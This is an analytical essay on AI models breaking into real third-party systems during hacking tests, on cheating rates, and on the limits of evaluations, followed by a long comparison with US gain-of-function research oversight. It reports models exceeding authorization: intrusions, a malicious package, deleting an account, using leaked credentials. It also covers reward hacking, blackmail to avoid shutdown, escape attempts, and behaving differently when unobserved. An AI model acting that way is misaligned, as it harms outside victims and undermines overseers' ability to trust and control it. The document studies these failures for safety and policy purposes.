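Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret text on its practice target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

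Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the owner's live database.

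An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 lost its target, a practice machine, when the machine shut down on schedule. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after it recognized that the company was real.

The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

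Other developers had similar cases. CNN (August 2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed an intrusion by its model. The Indian Express (September 2026) reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had also broken into other companies' systems.

These are the hardest cases so far for the view that good dispositions can make a dangerous capability safe. The models were using a skill that defenders want, and the victims were real. No user had asked the models to harm anyone, so better checks on users would not have helped.

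### What the testers got wrong

At first, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar also saw them mainly as containment failures.

Good evidence supports part of this view. The testers gave the models false information about the internet and did not tell them which systems were off limits. They also switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its public products. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

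To find out how much the setup mattered, Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs with changes. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it, just before its next action, to touch only the systems named in its task, and in none without the reminder. Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the real company's site in about 69% of unchanged replays, 23% after researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and none after a blunter note from the operator. The research model always ended the exercise when offered a way to do so without penalty just after losing its target.

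Clear limits and a working exit would therefore probably have prevented most of the harm. But an accidental internet connection doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access.

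### What the models got wrong

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and judged the models' conduct misaligned. It identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness, in which it continues the task even when that could do harm.

Mythos 5 was the clearest example of a model that could tell the internet was real but mostly failed to do so while trying to finish the exercise. Researchers gave separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence at only about 1% of its actions.

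Recognizing the danger didn't reliably stop Mythos 5 either. In one set of replays, the share in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when the evidence was stronger, but it went ahead about as often. It gave up its planned route only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

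Reminders also wore off quickly. If Mythos 5 took three more turns after being reminded of its limits, it stopped in only 40% of replays rather than 90%. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start of a long job may have little effect by the end.

Being watched may also have affected the model's answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but it is a reason not to rely on what a model tells its overseers.

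When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision had looked encouraging in July because the model was the newest of the three then under review, but it may have been luck. This is a reason not to judge a model's disposition from a single run.

None of the four models tried to hide what it had done, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the exercise. Their fault was pursuing an assigned task too persistently, which is probably easier to correct than the power-seeking scheming that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But a model with the same fault and control of a live network could still do enormous damage.

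### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Break-ins are too rare to show much about how models usually behave. A broader measure is how often models cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI finds a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the job.

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test repeats each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

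| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst for cheating. The wide range across models suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models and isn't an unavoidable result of making them capable.

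However, an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in each. The first model would be very unreliable for an employer whose work resembled that one scenario.

The results also depend on the test. In July, AISI reported on its tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the task. Most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

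A model's behavior can depend even more on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence about a large team, such as the roughly 60 subagents that worked together on Claude's earlier mathematical result.

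It is less clear whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behavior elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that it does, and an Anthropic experiment supports this. Researchers built a simplified imitation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released Anthropic models they tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

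### How far training can change a disposition

Developers can improve a model's dispositions considerably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models face fictional ethical dilemmas and some resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time, but Anthropic's summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so.

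Training a model on the reasons for good behavior worked better than training it on examples alone. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports an experiment in which training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%. Training a model to advise people on their own dilemmas did as much good with 3 million tokens as training on scenarios like the test did with 85 million. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on such scenarios improved scores on the test but not on separate audits.

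That is a reason to be cautious about any test that developers can train for. The models that broke into real systems were all newer than Haiku 4.5, so the blackmail test was a poor guide to how Claude models would behave in a hacking exercise. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the view of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. The team thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

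*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more hopeful results. AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the break-ins, so nobody could have set the agents to work on it.

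A developer may have a useful training method but not realize it is needed, because tests may not show how much it matters. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when it couldn't do a task within the rules, and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than scores normally vary between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

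### What tests can't show

Anthropic's tests before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe. They may have been too small to catch a rare fault. The company's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 similar exercises would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in.

But the fault was common in a situation that had itself been rare. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Repeating the old tests many more times would therefore have been less useful than thinking of this new one, and nobody can list every situation a model will meet.

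Newer models did better in the same exercise, with severe harm in 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another set of tests, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. A 33% rate of severe harm is still far too high for a model that will defend a live network. Anthropic warns that the figures may overstate the problem because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

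A further difficulty is that models increasingly recognize tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in a November review, says the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Suppose that a model recognizes a share *q* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in a share *r* of situations that it takes to be real. Testers will then see a failure rate of

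(1 − *q*) × *r*

If a model recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 20% of situations that seem real, the tests will show a failure rate of only 1%. A falling rate could mean that the model is behaving better or that it is getting better at spotting tests.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, models did severe harm only when they thought the situation was fake in some way. They were right, and perhaps would have behaved better in reality, but Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same judgment on the real internet. A model that is careless in simulations is safe only if it can reliably tell when a situation is real.

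Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of what it believes, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Testers can instead examine activity inside the model. When Anthropic did this for the Mythos 5 run, it found hints of unspoken doubt at 19% of the actions where the model had called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic considers this evidence weak because the tools that interpret the activity can produce made-up interpretations.

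### Reassurance that depends on limited ability

In October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic claimed there that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public.

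Evidence that a model is unlikely to act badly becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. The risk from misalignment is roughly the chance that a model acts badly multiplied by the chance that it can cause a catastrophe if it does. If a new model is half as likely to act badly but ten times as likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is five times as high. A more capable model is safer overall only if its dispositions have improved by more than its dangerous abilities have grown.

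Those abilities can grow very quickly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how AISI built a properly secured practice network, with no deliberate way in, and tested OpenAI's models on it with their safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer, failed all 12 attempts, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which is encouraging, but a lapse by this model could now do more damage than a lapse by its predecessor.

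Researchers who think well of today's models can still worry about this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic could probably solve the problem if doing so mainly takes careful operation and real concern for safety, but that the prospects are grim for everyone if it takes much more than that.

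For now, models can do much useful work, such as finding software flaws, without being able to cause a catastrophe. But the most demanding work of this kind, such as running alignment research or defending a country's networks without supervision, needs models that lack the limitations that reassured METR. Before giving a model one of those jobs, people would need strong evidence about its dispositions, which METR's review suggests Anthropic, at least, could not yet provide.

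## What the oversight of hazardous biology shows

Even when nobody can show that work is safe, a government can decide who may do it and under what conditions. The United States has tried this for more than twenty years with research on dangerous pathogens. Biologists alter viruses and bacteria to learn which changes would make them more dangerous, so that others can watch for those changes and prepare vaccines. But an experiment may create the threat that the biologists wanted to prevent.

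Biologists use the term gain-of-function research for any work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of this work is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, tried to identify in advance which experiments needed special care. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven "experiments of concern", defined by what they would achieve, such as making a vaccine ineffective, helping a pathogen spread or enabling it to infect new species. The Australian mousepox accident was one of the report's examples. The committee wanted universities to review such experiments before they began, but it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. The government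 set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity along the lines the committee proposed, but for eight years had no general policy requiring these reviews.

A dispute over the bird flu virus H5N1 followed. In 1997 the virus had passed directly from birds to people in Hong Kong, where the authorities stopped the outbreak by killing all the poultry in the city's markets and farms. The virus rarely spread between people, and scientists wanted to know whether it could become able to. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions that could spread between mammals. Both teams had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

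In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work while people discussed it, and did not resume until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. By March 2012 the board had seen revised papers and changed its mind, although a third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both complete papers were published that spring and summer.

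No one outside the two teams and their funders weighed the risks until the viruses existed and many scientists had seen or heard the results, so the only decision left was how much to publish.

### How a project gets reviewed

In March 2012 the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. A project needed review if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven listed effects, which were similar to the experiments of concern from 2004. Funding agencies reviewed their own projects, and a 2014 policy required researchers' institutions to review them too. If they found a danger, they agreed on a plan to reduce it, which might mean changing an experiment or limiting what the researchers published. The agency could withdraw funding if no plan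 was good enough.

Two accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014 made people more worried. Staff at one sent out live anthrax bacteria, believing they were dead, and staff at the other found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but that autumn the government paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

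The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, introduced a review framework. An agency that wanted to fund work on an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" had to send the proposal to a department panel. The panel asked whether the likely benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.

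| Policy | Which projects need review | Who weighs benefit against risk | What can happen to a project that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | Those with one of 15 agents and one of seven effects | The funding agency, later with the researcher's institution | Changes to the work, limits on publication, loss of funding |
| 2017 framework | Those expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | A panel at HHS | Changes to the work, refusal of funding |
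| 2026 policy | Those with any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | The institution, then one review body for the whole government | No federal funding |

### The few projects that reached the 2017 panel

According to the magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead. They included two projects to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible, both of which received funding. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, examined the records of those two projects in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

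The small number isn't necessarily a failure, since the framework covered only a small subset of research and other projects may have stayed below its threshold because researchers chose safer designs. But there is good evidence that the referral process had gaps. Agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, and GAO found that HHS had never given them a standard for what this meant, so the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the panel would see it.

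The definition was also narrow. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) warned that by emphasizing pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, the framework could miss others that could cause a pandemic. Reason describes the case critics cite most, in which NIH funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the panel never reviewed them. NIH has maintained that the work fell outside the definition, but if that is right, the case is still an argument against the definition.

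### The rules in late 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy to replace both the DURC rules and the 2017 framework. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the new policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus in a New York Times interview (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

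Hardly anyone used the 2024 policy. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". On May 7, NIH (2025) rescinded its instructions for following the policy. In June it began suspending projects that met the order's definition and told researchers it would not consider requests for exceptions.

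The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. It drops the list of agents and covers all of them. The seven outcomes that trigger review are almost the same as the seven effects from 2012. A project now goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work could have any of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society.
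2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to write a first analysis of risks and benefits. An official there certifies that the application is truthful.
3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single independent body for the whole government reviews these, if possible within 90 days.
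4. The agency makes the decision. It may fund the project if the review finds that the work isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. Otherwise the project gets no federal money.

Reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and drugs against its possible harm. A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

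Much of this system may not be operating yet. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed instructions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, included none from NIH. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. As of late 2026, the ban on federal funding is official policy, the older DURC and gain-of-function policies no longer apply, and researchers with borderline projects are still waiting for a way to get them approved. Separate laws on who may possess the most dangerous pathogens remain in force.

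### How good the system has been

The best argument for the system is that it requires someone to consider the danger before an experiment begins, and that it can change a project instead of just allowing or forbidding it. Universities depend on federal money, so they have a strong reason to comply. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS agencies generally assess the risks of pathogen research and can refuse funding if those risks can't be reduced. Over the previous decade, GAO had made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of such work, and by December 2025 the government had adopted all but nine. Those nine included its 2023 recommendation to set a clear standard for referrals.

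The system's reliance on money is also its main weakness, since the government has little hold over people who don't need its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal rules generally don't cover privately funded research, apart from the laws on possessing certain agents. The 2026 policy goes somewhat further by requiring any institution that takes federal money for life sciences to check all its research in the field and report risky private projects each year. It only encourages companies that take no such money to do the same.

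A short list leaves some pathogens without review, but adding a pathogen can burden legitimate work. When COVID-19 appeared, HHS officials told GAO that putting the virus on the list of controlled agents would burden the clinics that were testing and treating patients. The law allowed HHS to waive the requirements for listed agents for no more than 60 days in an emergency.

Replacing the list with a broad description creates a different problem. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. Lipsitch thinks the new policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function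 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, replies that the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into one clear standard. The text only partly supports that reply, because the policy's reach depends heavily on what counts as serious harm to society.

Reviewers also have to weigh benefits and risks that they may only be able to guess at. Nobody has managed to measure the benefits. GAO found that this research has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts don't broadly agree on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. They do broadly agree that it carries risks.

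### Applying the rules to AI

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis propose using the DURC approach for research on language models, and they think its criteria can be rewritten to fit. They accept that the approach has had drawbacks as well as advantages in biology, but argue that it would make society more aware of what these models can do.

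US policy on biology has been cautious about reviewing software. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Review begins when somebody proposes to make the agent. A White House group will monitor how AI and biology develop together. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban.

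This is a defensible place to draw the line in biology as long as laboratory work remains hard. An attacker with a design still has to get the DNA, and the US government is tightening control of that step. By July 2027, researchers with NIH grants will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow federal screening rules. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make such screening mandatory.

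Cyberattacks and manipulation have no laboratory step. A working exploit is dangerous as soon as a model has written it, so a rule that takes effect when physical work begins would never apply. Reviewers would have to examine the model itself or the project that produces it.

### Where AI differs from a pathogen experiment

A biologist can usually say what an experiment is for, and other biologists can judge which of the seven outcomes it might have. But developers train a general model to be better at nearly everything, and Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was largely a by-product. Under the 2026 policy, an outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". By that standard, the risk of cyberattack alone would make review necessary for almost every new leading model.

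Screening would be easier for AI than for biology because only a few companies train the most capable models. Nobody would need to search thousands of grant applications for the few dangerous ones. As a made-up example, if five companies each trained four such models a year, a panel could review all 20 and wouldn't depend on developers to choose which ones it saw.

Weighing benefits against risks would be much harder for a general AI model than for a flu experiment. The experiment has a limited set of possible benefits, but the model's benefits include almost everything people might do with it, so a developer could claim enough benefit to outweigh nearly any risk. A panel could better judge particular decisions, such as whether to train a model on exploit writing, let it use the internet during a test, or publish its weights.

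Publishing a model's weights is the decision most like publishing the bird flu papers, because neither can be undone. But using a flu paper still takes a laboratory and a lot of skill, and a downloaded model supplies the skill itself. A thief can copy the weights just as easily, so reviewers would have to check a developer's security even if it didn't plan to publish anything.

Keeping a model private also does less to make it safe than containing a virus does. The modified flu viruses might have escaped, or somebody might have misused the results, but a virus can't deliberately try to get out of a laboratory. The Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during internal tests, so a review held just before public release would have come too late, as the argument over publication did in 2012.

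The government also can't control AI companies by threatening to withhold research grants, because the companies raise their money privately. It would need a law, or it could make review a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. That condition would work only on companies that valued those sales. Neither approach would reach developers in other countries. Biology has the same gap, since US officials had a say over Fouchier's work in the Netherlands only because it had American funding.

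### The closest match is research that makes bad AIs on purpose

Some alignment research resembles gain-of-function research much more closely than ordinary model training does. To learn how an AI might come to deceive people or seek power, researchers train one to misbehave and then study it. For example, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, and it went on to attack a simulated company.

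The DURC approach would suit such projects with few changes. Each has a stated purpose and a harmful trait that the researchers can name beforehand. Reviewers could ask how the researchers will contain the model, who can copy it and whether it will be deleted afterward. Reviewers could approve work on a small model that can do little damage in minutes, but they would need to be much more careful with a project that gives hidden aims to a model as capable as Mythos 5.

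The 2017 panel's question about safer methods would be especially useful here. A smaller model might show the same fault, and a harmless subject can sometimes stand in for a dangerous one, as when Rathi and Radford used medicine to test methods of filtering training data. A safer substitute won't always work, since some faults may appear only in highly capable models. In that case the researchers would at least have to explain why they needed the dangerous version.

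### Rules worth copying

Tests of hacking ability would also benefit from review before they start. A reviewer who asked for proof that the test network was isolated might have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins with very little effort. The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would also suit these tests. But a reporting deadline only helps if somebody is watching the test, and Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August.

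Independent weighing is harder to arrange. GAO judges oversight of dangerous activities by whether the overseer can carry out reviews, has technical expertise, is independent, shares key information with those affected, and has the authority to enforce its decisions. METR's reviews of Anthropic meet only part of this standard, since Anthropic can redact what METR publishes and METR can't stop a project. The 2017 panel had the backing of a government department, but hardly any projects reached it.

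Whoever writes such rules for AI should also decide whether work can continue until reviewers are ready. Biologists whose projects NIH suspended in mid-2025 had been waiting for about 17 months by late November 2026. A tuberculosis laboratory may survive a delay that long, though the delay harms its patients and staff. In AI, several generations of models come out in 17 months. If work had to stop until reviewers were ready, defenders could lose most of the benefit of an early model. If it could continue, developers might finish the dangerous part before anyone had reviewed it. One compromise would be to let low-risk work go ahead if reviewers hadn't answered within a fixed time, and to make the most hazardous projects wait for approval however long it took.
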